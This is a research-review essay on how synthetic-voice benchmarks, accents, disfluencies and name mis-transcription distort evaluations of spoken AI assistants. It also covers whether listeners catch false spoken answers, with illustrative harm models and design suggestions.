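Most spoken tests take a written question and have software read it aloud in a clear voice. This is cheap, and *PolySpeech-100* (2026) describes it as a growing trend in evaluations of new speech models. Real users differ from these recordings in several ways:

- They have accents that the model may rarely have met in training.
- They talk in kitchens and cars, where noise affects cascades and LALMs differently.
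- They hesitate, repeat themselves and correct a word halfway through a sentence.
- They phrase a question more loosely than someone writing it down. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) criticizes benchmarks for reusing written questions that do not match what people ask aloud.
- They say unfamiliar names quickly or with the wrong stress.

Even a good synthetic copy of a real voice lacks some features of real recordings. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three listeners compared real recordings with synthetic versions of the same text. All three noticed that only the real recordings had background sounds and that real speakers varied their pace, while the copies usually kept a steady pace.

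### The same questions in both kinds of voice

The simplest check is to ask the same questions in a human voice and a synthetic one. Chen and colleagues did this with 200 questions that volunteers had recorded on their own devices. All six systems gave better answers to the synthetic versions. For five of them, the difference was at most 0.21 on a five-point scale, but the large audio-language model VITA scored 2.15 with human speech and 3.21 with synthetic speech. Only two neighboring systems traded places in the ranking. The synthetic questions therefore predicted the ranking well but overestimated how well VITA would answer real users.

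Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, made a similar comparison with 385 unscripted conversations, which test memory and consistency more than factual knowledge. They transcribed the speakers' words and had software read the transcripts aloud. Models that replied in text passed 7.5% more of the tests on average with the synthetic voice, and GPT Realtime's score rose from 24.2% to 29.4%. When the same models replied in speech, they scored slightly lower with the synthetic voice. The transcripts left out some of the speakers' hesitations, so the voice was not the only difference between the two versions.

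A test can use human voices and still be unrealistic. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compares benchmark scores with 776 ratings from people who had ten-minute conversations with seven models. The correlation levelled off at 0.85, even with the full set of benchmarks. This is fairly high, but the ratings measure satisfaction, and a user can be satisfied with a false answer.

### A finding that natural speech overturned

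Small differences in score can matter when a study's conclusion changes with them. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues describe such a case from their own work in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*

The study compared Qwen2-Audio with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. Each system received a recording of a passage and a typed question about it, with instructions to say so if the audio did not contain the information. Some questions had no answer in the recording. Answering one of these counted as a hallucination, and declining a question that the recording did answer counted as an over-refusal.

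The first set had 100 questions about passages in synthetic speech. The cascade hallucinated on 1 of the 40 unanswerable questions (2.5%) and refused to answer 6.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen2-Audio hallucinated on 17.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused to answer 61.7% of the answerable ones. The cascade worked only from a transcript, so the recordings evidently contained enough information to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This suggested that Qwen2-Audio recognized the speech well enough but reasoned badly about it.

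The researchers then repeated the test with 376 questions about passages that 40 people had read aloud:

| System | Hallucination, synthetic | Over-refusal, synthetic | Hallucination, natural | Over-refusal, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 2.5% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 0.7% |

On natural speech, the cascade was no better than Qwen2-Audio at recognizing unanswerable questions. It also refused more of the answerable ones and got fewer of them right (69%, compared with 79% for Qwen2-Audio). On the synthetic questions, the cascade's caution had made it look like the better choice.

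### Separating the voice from the questions

The second set differed from the first in two ways. It used human voices, and people rather than a language model had written its unanswerable questions. Those questions came from SQuAD 2.0, whose writers were told to make them look answerable.

To separate the two changes, Nesterenko and colleagues found 26 passages for which they had both a synthetic and a human recording, and asked the same 214 questions about each version. Of these, 126 were unanswerable. The hallucination rates were:

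| System | Model-written questions, synthetic voice | Human-written questions, synthetic voice | Human-written questions, human voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 2.5% | 11.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 78.6% | 72.2% |

The cascade's rate rose by 9 points with the harder questions and by 55 with the human voice. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose by 61 points with the harder questions, and its change with the human voice could be due to chance. The voice comparison is better controlled, because the question comparison also involved different passages and shorter recordings.

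Only the transcript changed between the two voices in the cascade, so something about the transcripts must have caused the jump, though it is unclear what. Whisper wrote "Ontario" for "Monterey" in one human recording, which easily explains a wrong answer to an answerable question. It is harder to see why such errors would make a text model invent answers to questions that have none. Whisper's word error rate for each voice would help explain this, as would the text model's results with the exact text of each passage, but the researchers report neither. They also used one speech synthesizer and two systems built from Qwen models, so a jump of 55 points may be unusual.

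An older experiment supports the idea that synthetic speech misleads mainly because it is easier to transcribe. In *AudioChatLlama*, Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023) grouped spoken questions by how many words a recognizer got wrong. Among synthetic questions with few errors, a cascade and a LALM each answered 80% acceptably. With many errors, the cascade fell to 40% and the LALM to 52%. Results were similar for recorded human questions, where the cascade fell from 80% to 42% and the LALM from 78% to 48%. Each group had only 50 questions, but the kind of voice seemed to matter little once the error rates were similar.

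The Nesterenko study can inform the design of tests for factual voice assistants, but its rates do not estimate how often an assistant will make up a fact, such as the name of a prime minister, because its questions were typed and were about the contents of a recording.

### A probe that runs before the answer

Despite the instruction, both systems answered about two thirds of the unanswerable questions on natural speech. The researchers therefore tried to use Qwen2-Audio's internal state before it produced a word to predict whether it would make something up.

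The researchers took the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, after the model had processed both the recording and the question. They also had the model answer each question ten times and measured the share of wrong answers. They then trained a linear probe, similar to the one used to detect outdated facts in text models, to predict that share from the hidden state. They kept questions about the same passage together when splitting the data into training and test sets, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognizing the recording.

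The best version of the probe distinguished unanswerable questions that the model would answer from those it would not with an AUROC of 0.773. The usual alternative, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, so a model that invents the same answer every time looks confident. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.506, no better than guessing. For 92% of the questions, all ten attempts got the same verdict, so there was little variation to measure.

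The signal appeared only where the model had combined the recording with the question, not in the parts of the hidden state that represent the audio alone.

In principle, an assistant could use such a probe to say "I don't know" without the delay of generating ten answers. The evidence is still limited. The 0.773 result is the best of sixteen versions, and only 25 of the 235 questions were ones the model tended not to answer. More importantly, the researchers trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions. An assistant also receives questions it can answer, and nobody knows how many of those the probe would cause it to decline.

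### Casual wording and fillers

Some of the accuracy that models lose on real speech comes from how people word their questions. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite written test questions as someone might say them. One rewritten question began "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper". They then gave the rewritten questions to five text models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The test used no audio, so any drop in accuracy came from the wording.

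Across five models and six benchmarks, accuracy was reliably lower with casual wording than with written wording in 21 of 30 comparisons and reliably higher in one. The average loss was 4.5 percentage points, and about half that for wording that resembled a prepared talk.

Adding the fillers "um" and "you know" to the original written questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. But deleting the fillers from the casual versions did not improve accuracy, because the rest of the casual wording was enough to cause the loss.

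The researchers examined 20 arithmetic problems that Llama 3.1 8B had solved in their written version but not in a casual, rambling one. The model had made no arithmetic mistakes, but in 11 cases it had attached a fact to the wrong thing. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times, and the model had to work out how many plays were left in total on two DVDs already played 356 and 135 times. It calculated 644 + 865 = 1,509 from the written version, but in the casual version it took 1,000 as the total for both discs and answered 509.

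A short factual question has fewer facts to mix up, so casual wording should reduce accuracy less. It lowered scores by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and by 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, but both tests were multiple-choice and neither directly tests whether a model can recall a name. The rewritten questions averaged about 8 fillers in 69 words, more than twice the intended rate, so they may exaggerate how people talk. The rewriting also changed the meaning of 3 of the 20 problems.

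Cleaning up the transcript can lower accuracy. When a language model rewrote the casual questions as concise prose, accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems fell by 26 points. Developers should test such a step before adding it between the recognizer and the text model.

Self-corrections are probably a bigger danger for short factual questions than fillers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a speaker who asks about "the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon". A model that misses the correction may explain the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm causes it. In their tests, such corrections lowered answer quality by 13% on average and mispronounced words lowered it by 20%, while grammatical errors made little difference. Corrections lowered the cascade's answer quality by only 3%. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) reports that 22 speech models struggled with hesitant speech. Both studies used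 synthetic recordings, and a synthetic voice reading "uh" from a script at best approximates someone searching for a word.

### Accents

SD-QA, the factual part of VoiceBench, contains questions recorded by speakers from 11 accent groups. Chen and colleagues found that systems performed similarly on American, British and Australian accents but noticeably worse on Indian and Philippine ones. The cascade performed best across accents. The SD-QA scores in VoiceBench's main results are for American speakers only, so they probably overstate the accuracy a user in Manila would get.

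The researchers repeated the accent test with synthetic accents, on a different set of questions, and the losses were smaller. They suspect that software which imitates an accent stays too close to standard English. Results from other tests with synthetic accents are mixed:

- *τ-Voice* (2026) tests voice agents on customer service tasks for a shop. Accents lowered the success rate by 10 points on average, more than noise did, but the loss was 1 point for Google's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's.
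- *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that two speech models transcribed all the accents about equally well, with word error rates of 6% to 9%.
- In *MMA-ASIA* (2025), which asks about Asian cultures, some national accents raised accuracy. A Qwen model gained 3.6% with a Japanese accent, possibly because the accent hinted at which country the question concerned.

Tests with synthetic accents cannot show how well an assistant works for real speakers. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), leading speech recognizers with error rates below 10% on standard recordings get 20% to 40% of words wrong in African-accented English. *SD-QA* (2021) reports two limits of its own recordings: the speakers read written questions instead of asking their own, and where people live is a poor guide to their accent.

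A speech recognizer's error rate is a useful warning, but the assistant's answers still need to be tested. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken banking requests from people with different British accents. Across systems, word error rate had a correlation of −0.93 with the assistant's accuracy in choosing which software tool to call, but it could still miss failures on particular tasks.

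### A true answer about the wrong person

Word error rates are least informative about names because they count every wrong word equally. A recognizer that garbles "Agatha Christie" is more likely to spoil a factual answer than one that writes "is" for "was".

*Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) counted names separately in recordings of English learners from India, Indonesia and Latin America. One recognizer, Parakeet, got 13% to 21% of the words wrong but captured only 54% to 55% of the names. Whisper captured 77% to 79%. Names had to be spelled exactly, so some of the misses would do no harm. A text model can probably work out who "agatha cristee" is, but it has no way to recover the right name if the recognizer writes a different real one.

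Fathullah and colleagues give an example of this. A person asked their LALM aloud to describe Joseph Scaliger and his contributions to the understanding of history. Scaliger was a French scholar who lived from 1540 to 1609, but the model replied that Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950) was an Austrian-American economist.

Every claim in that reply is true, but a benchmark with Scaliger's details in its answer key would mark the reply wrong, as if the model lacked information about him. The information was in the LALM's text model, Llama 2, but the LALM lost the name before it reached that model. The researchers had built the LALM without changing any of Llama 2's weights, and they gave the same recording to a cascade that used the same text model. The cascade transcribed the recording perfectly and described Scaliger correctly.

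This is one example from a 2023 model, so it shows how such an error can happen but not how often. Small transcription errors can reduce accuracy in other languages too. In the Korean study, Jung and Choi collected 1,206 transcripts that differed from the spoken question by a single character. The text model answered 53% of these exactly right, compared with 73% of all the questions when it received their original text. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions.

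### Logging what the model heard

A test can distinguish errors like the Schumpeter one from ignorance if it records more than whether each answer was right. In a cascade, researchers only have to save the transcript. Husain and colleagues used a language model to sort transcription errors into six categories, with any garbled name going into the category for names even if it also fit another. The model's choices matched people's on 84% of 210 examples and were most reliable for names, the errors that matter most here.

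A LALM produces no transcript of the question, but its answer can show which question it responded to. "The prime minister of Slovakia is Robert Fico" shows which country the model answered about, while "Robert Fico" alone is ambiguous. Researchers could therefore ask for answers in full sentences and score each one twice, first against the question the speaker asked and then against the question the answer implies. The reply about Schumpeter fails the first check and passes the second, so they would count it as a mishearing.

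A text model can also confuse two similar names in writing, so researchers would still need the typed version of each question for comparison.

The test should also include the difficult recordings that AudioCRAG's synthetic set leaves out. Nesterenko and colleagues listened to 12 recordings in which an automatic check had failed to find the expected answer. In 8 of them, the answer was clearly audible but the recognizer had garbled a name, for example writing "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq". They kept those 8 because removing them would have made the cascade look better than it was.

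## Whether listeners catch false spoken answers

A researcher with the recording, the answer key and a typed copy of the question can work out why an assistant answered "Robert Golob", but the person who asked hears only the name. The error does harm if that person believes and acts on it. People disagree about whether this is more likely with a spoken answer than with a written one.

Some argue that speech needs a stricter standard of accuracy than text. A listener usually hears a single answer, sees no sources, cannot reread the answer and may be driving or cooking. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), which describes an audio map for blind and low-vision people, points out that checking a spoken answer requires another device, another sense or another person, and by then the answer is gone. Others reply that people seldom check written answers either, so voice adds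 little risk.

Even a small difference would affect many people, since more than 150 million people use voice and dictation in ChatGPT alone each week. OpenAI lists uses such as hands-free help and chatting during a commute, when looking something up is awkward.

### The same answers heard and read

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people the same true and false AI answers in speech and in text. The closest match is a pair of experiments from 2023, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024). In these experiments, 556 people in the UK received six short answers to general-knowledge questions. One group watched videos of an Alexa speaker giving the answers, another watched ChatGPT type them, and a third read them on what looked like a Wikipedia page.

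Half the answers contained two to four errors. Some were contradictions that a person could spot without knowing the subject. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

A second experiment, with 666 people, used four of the six topics. The researchers compared how well each group told accurate answers from inaccurate ones:

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
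|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia page | Listeners did worse | Listeners did worse |
| Voice and typed chat | Listeners did worse | No reliable difference |
| Typed chat and encyclopedia page | No reliable difference | Chat readers did worse |

Listeners were reliably worse at catching errors than people who read a static page, but not reliably worse than people who read a chatbot's reply. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people miss more when they listen and also judge information less critically when it arrives as conversation. The effects were small to medium.

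Few participants said they had looked facts up (44 of 600 in one experiment and 50 of 716 in the other), and the share did not differ between speech and text. The main results exclude these people. The questions were someone else's, so participants had little reason to check the answers.

Participants also said they trusted online encyclopedias more than voice assistants or chatbots, yet they found the same information more credible when an assistant delivered it. Surveys about trust in voice assistants are therefore a poor way to predict whether people will catch the assistants' errors.

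An earlier study of smart speakers, described in the University of Tübingen's *Hearing or Reading*, similarly found that people noticed contradictions less often when they heard an answer than when they read it. One such answer listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms.

A voice can make an answer seem more accurate even when the text is on the screen. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions. Everyone saw the written answers, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them. Those who heard the voice rated the answers more accurate, though the effect was weaker for questions about medication and careers. They were no less likely overall to say they would check the answer elsewhere. Both groups could reread the text, so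 the lack of a written record cannot explain the higher ratings. The experiment measured ratings and stated intentions, not whether anyone caught an error.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked 94 people to rate pairs of AI answers that they either heard or read. Readers gave the answers almost the same scores as the people who had originally received them in writing, while listeners scored them about 7 points out of 100 higher. Listeners and readers preferred the same answer for 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance. In their comments, listeners wrote more than readers about whether an answer helped the user and less about detail. If listeners pay less attention to detail, they may also miss a wrong name or date, but the study did not test this.

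In *I Told You So!*, people judged true and false statements by human speakers, presented as audio, transcripts or video. The format made no reliable difference to their accuracy, which supports the view that voice adds little risk. But a person may give away a lie, whereas a voice model can read a true name and a false one in the same tone.

### How often people check what they read

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers, rather than asking them if they did. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the page, and made three of the answers wrong. Participants could search the web using a button below the chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

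Of the participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. Only 1% of the pages participants visited came from links the chatbot supplied. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots more visited fewer websites.

Checking did not always work, either. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. People who used a second AI tool were more accurate. People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. This may make outdated facts harder to catch, because someone who half remembers Robert Golob may take hearing his name as confirmation.

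Far more people checked in this experiment than in the two experiments by Anderl and colleagues, probably because they had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for accuracy. If checking depends this much on convenience, it should be rarer among people who are driving or cooking.

A friendly tone also made people less critical. In the experiment, half of the chatbot answers shown to every participant were wrong, and some participants saw the answers with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". After adjusting for other factors, the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, though its effect on final accuracy was not statistically reliable. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that an authoritative style may also invite trust. These results come from text, so the warm, fluent voices of models such as GPT-Live could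 have a stronger or weaker effect.

Other experiments confirm that reading gives limited protection:

- In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw no sources or explanation agreed with 78% of incorrect written answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower.
- Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, tested 405 people and found that false health claims seemed more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an online article. A discussion forum had a similar effect, so the cause may be the conversational format and not the AI.
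- Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot by text. If participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right did no better.

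The result from Jones and colleagues matters for voice assistants because users seldom get such feedback. Someone who hears the wrong name for the prime minister while driving may not discover the error for months.

### Medical questions put to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

The studies above measure belief, but *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) measured what people would do after consulting an assistant. The researchers gave 54 people written scenarios about medication and emergencies and asked them to question Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words and then decide what to do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the harm each action could cause.

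Participants reported an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death. In one scenario, the participant was taking the opioid OxyContin and wanted to know how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded it was fine to drink until then.

| Assistant | Tasks | Action reported | Potentially harmful | Harmful share of actions | Median trust (1–7) |
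|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 1 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 27% | 6 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 35% | 4 |

Siri ran on a tablet and often showed web pages. Participants said they trusted it most because they could read its sources and see what it had heard. It also led to the most potentially harmful actions, mainly because it gave people something to act on far more often. The share of reported actions that were potentially harmful was somewhat higher for Google Assistant, which had no screen, but the numbers are too small to show that a screen helped.

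These are worst-case ratings, because the judges considered what might happen if someone repeated the action over time, and the researchers wrote the scenarios to be difficult and potentially dangerous. Participants could open Siri's links but could not run their own web searches, which prevented some of the checking that people might do at home. The researchers blamed the user alone in 20 of the 44 cases they analyzed in detail, often for leaving out part of the scenario.

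Alexa failed in 92% of its tasks in 2018, usually in obvious ways. Current assistants use large language models, can search the web and answer most questions fluently. They make fewer mistakes on simple questions, and in NewsGuard's audit ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each failed on only 5% of neutral prompts. But a fluent false answer is harder to notice than "Sorry, I don't know that one." The voices have also become more natural. Anderl and colleagues used recordings of an older Alexa, and they expect conversation to affect credibility more in real interactions than in their experiments.

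### When a more accurate assistant does more harm

The effect of trust on harm is easier to see in a simple model:

Share of questions acted on wrongly = false-answer rate × share of false answers not caught

The model assumes that people act on every answer they do not catch. A person can catch a false answer by knowing better, by noticing a contradiction or by checking it successfully. The figures here are illustrative:

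| Assistant | False answers | Not caught | Acted on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant, often checked | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Newer assistant, checked as often | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Newer assistant, seldom checked | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The newer assistant gives half as many false answers, so it would do half the harm if people checked it as carefully as the older one. If they trust it so much that they catch only one false answer in ten, it does slightly more harm, because 9% of its answers are false and uncaught, compared with 8% for the older one. The two do equal harm when people miss 80% of the newer assistant's false answers, since 10% × 80% is 8%.

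This effect is limited because once the newer assistant's false-answer rate falls below 8%, it cannot do more harm per question than the older one, even if listeners catch none of its false answers. It can still do more harm in total if people ask it more questions. At a 5% false-answer rate with no checking, 200 questions to the newer assistant lead to 10 wrong actions, compared with 8 from 100 questions to the older one.

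Alexa and Siri in 2018 are a real example of the same mechanism. Alexa failed at most tasks, but its failures were obvious, and only 1.5% of its tasks ended in a potentially harmful action, compared with 21% of Siri's. But the model leaves out the benefits. Siri also led to 73 actions that the judges considered harmless, compared with 9 for Alexa.

People may well check an assistant's answers less as it improves, because they see less evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on chatbots started high and fell only when people saw such evidence.

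The model also lets us compare speech with text. Suppose that 10% of a text assistant's answers are false and readers miss 70% of those, so people act wrongly on 7% of questions. If listeners miss 80%, a voice assistant with the same accuracy raises that figure to 8%. If 15% of the voice assistant's answers are false, the figure rises to 12%. In this example, weaker checking by listeners adds one percentage point, and the voice assistant's lower accuracy adds four. The case for a stricter standard therefore doesn't depend on listeners being much more gullible than readers, because a less accurate voice assistant would do more harm even if both groups caught errors equally often.

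If one in ten of the 150 million weekly users asked one factual question aloud each week and acted wrongly on 1% of the answers, there would be 150,000 wrong actions a week. These assumptions are also illustrative, and most of the actions would be trivial.

### Spoken dates, sources and hedges

An assistant could say how old its information is, as in "According to a page from March 2025, the prime minister of Slovenia is Robert Golob." The date would warn a listener that the answer might be outdated, and repeating the country's name would help the listener notice if the assistant had misheard the question. Similarly, Bickmore and colleagues recommended that assistants answering medical questions confirm what the user said before giving advice. Stating the date and repeating the name would do little to expose an invented fact, because a model can invent the date as well. No published experiment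 appears to have tested whether spoken dates help people catch outdated answers.

Naming a source aloud is risky because it may raise listeners' trust even when the answer is wrong. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), source attribution raised trust in written answers more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions, and people's trust did not always match the quality of the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) stresses that naming a source is different from giving evidence for a claim, and that the same assistant may produce both the claim and the name of its source.

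In the 2018 study, a participant asked Google Assistant about combining Xanax with melatonin, two sedatives that interact. The assistant named a website, Xanax-wiki.com, and read out a garbled summary that mentioned the interaction but also said that the two reduce anxiety when taken together. The participant decided that it was safe to combine them, and the judges rated the potential harm as severe. Hearing the name of a website mostly gives listeners a reason to believe the answer, whereas a reader could have opened the site.

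Spoken hedges such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" could prompt people to check answers. There seem to be no good results on hedges in spoken AI answers. In earlier work from other settings, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

Hedging helps only if it is selective. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are false and people accept 90% of all answers, so they accept 9 false answers and 81 true ones. If the assistant hedges every answer and acceptance falls to 70%, they accept 7 false answers and 63 true ones, which is 2 fewer errors but also 18 fewer correct answers. If the assistant instead hedges only 15 answers, 7 of them false, and people accept 40% of those, they accept on average 5.5 false answers and 77 true ones. That is 3.5 fewer errors and only 4 fewer correct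 answers than with no hedging.

These figures are illustrative, and real assistants may not be able to hedge so precisely. A model's confidence is a weak guide to whether a fact has changed, so an assistant might answer "Robert Golob" without a hedge.

A plain "I don't know" may work better spoken than written. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), people deciding whether to eat at a restaurant were more likely to mention a missing grade when it was withheld in conversation than when it was withheld in a Yelp listing. A pause in the conversation made them even more likely to mention it.

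### Cards on a screen

ChatGPT Voice can now show cards for topics such as weather, stocks and sports while it talks. A card for the Slovenia question could give the name, the source's date and a link. Anderl and colleagues found that people spotted errors best on a static page, which supports this design as long as the card looks more like an encyclopedia entry than a chat message.

People may not use a screen to check an answer, though. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) notes that people often do not meaningfully inspect the sources that AI search tools cite. Bickmore and colleagues describe a participant who told Siri about a man who had held his chest and fallen. The screen showed that Siri had misheard, displaying a garbled version of the sentence that mentioned "Watertown". The participant then asked only what to do "if a guy falls down", leaving out the most important symptom,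 and found advice about falls, although the man in the scenario might have been having a heart attack.

Cards also don't help someone using a speaker without a screen, and a driver should not be reading them. An assistant could save the card to the user's phone, which would at least preserve the answer and its source for later. People may be satisfied with an imperfect assistant in a car; *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) reports favorable ratings for one despite flaws in its support.

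Blind users need a remedy they can hear. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants compared answers from several AI apps when accuracy mattered, and some turned to a sighted person for questions about medication. The researchers suggest that assistants could do some of this work by running extra checks in the background or offering alternative answers. For the Slovenia question, an assistant might tell a blind user or a driver, "An older page names Robert Golob, but a government page from June 2026 names Janez Janša."
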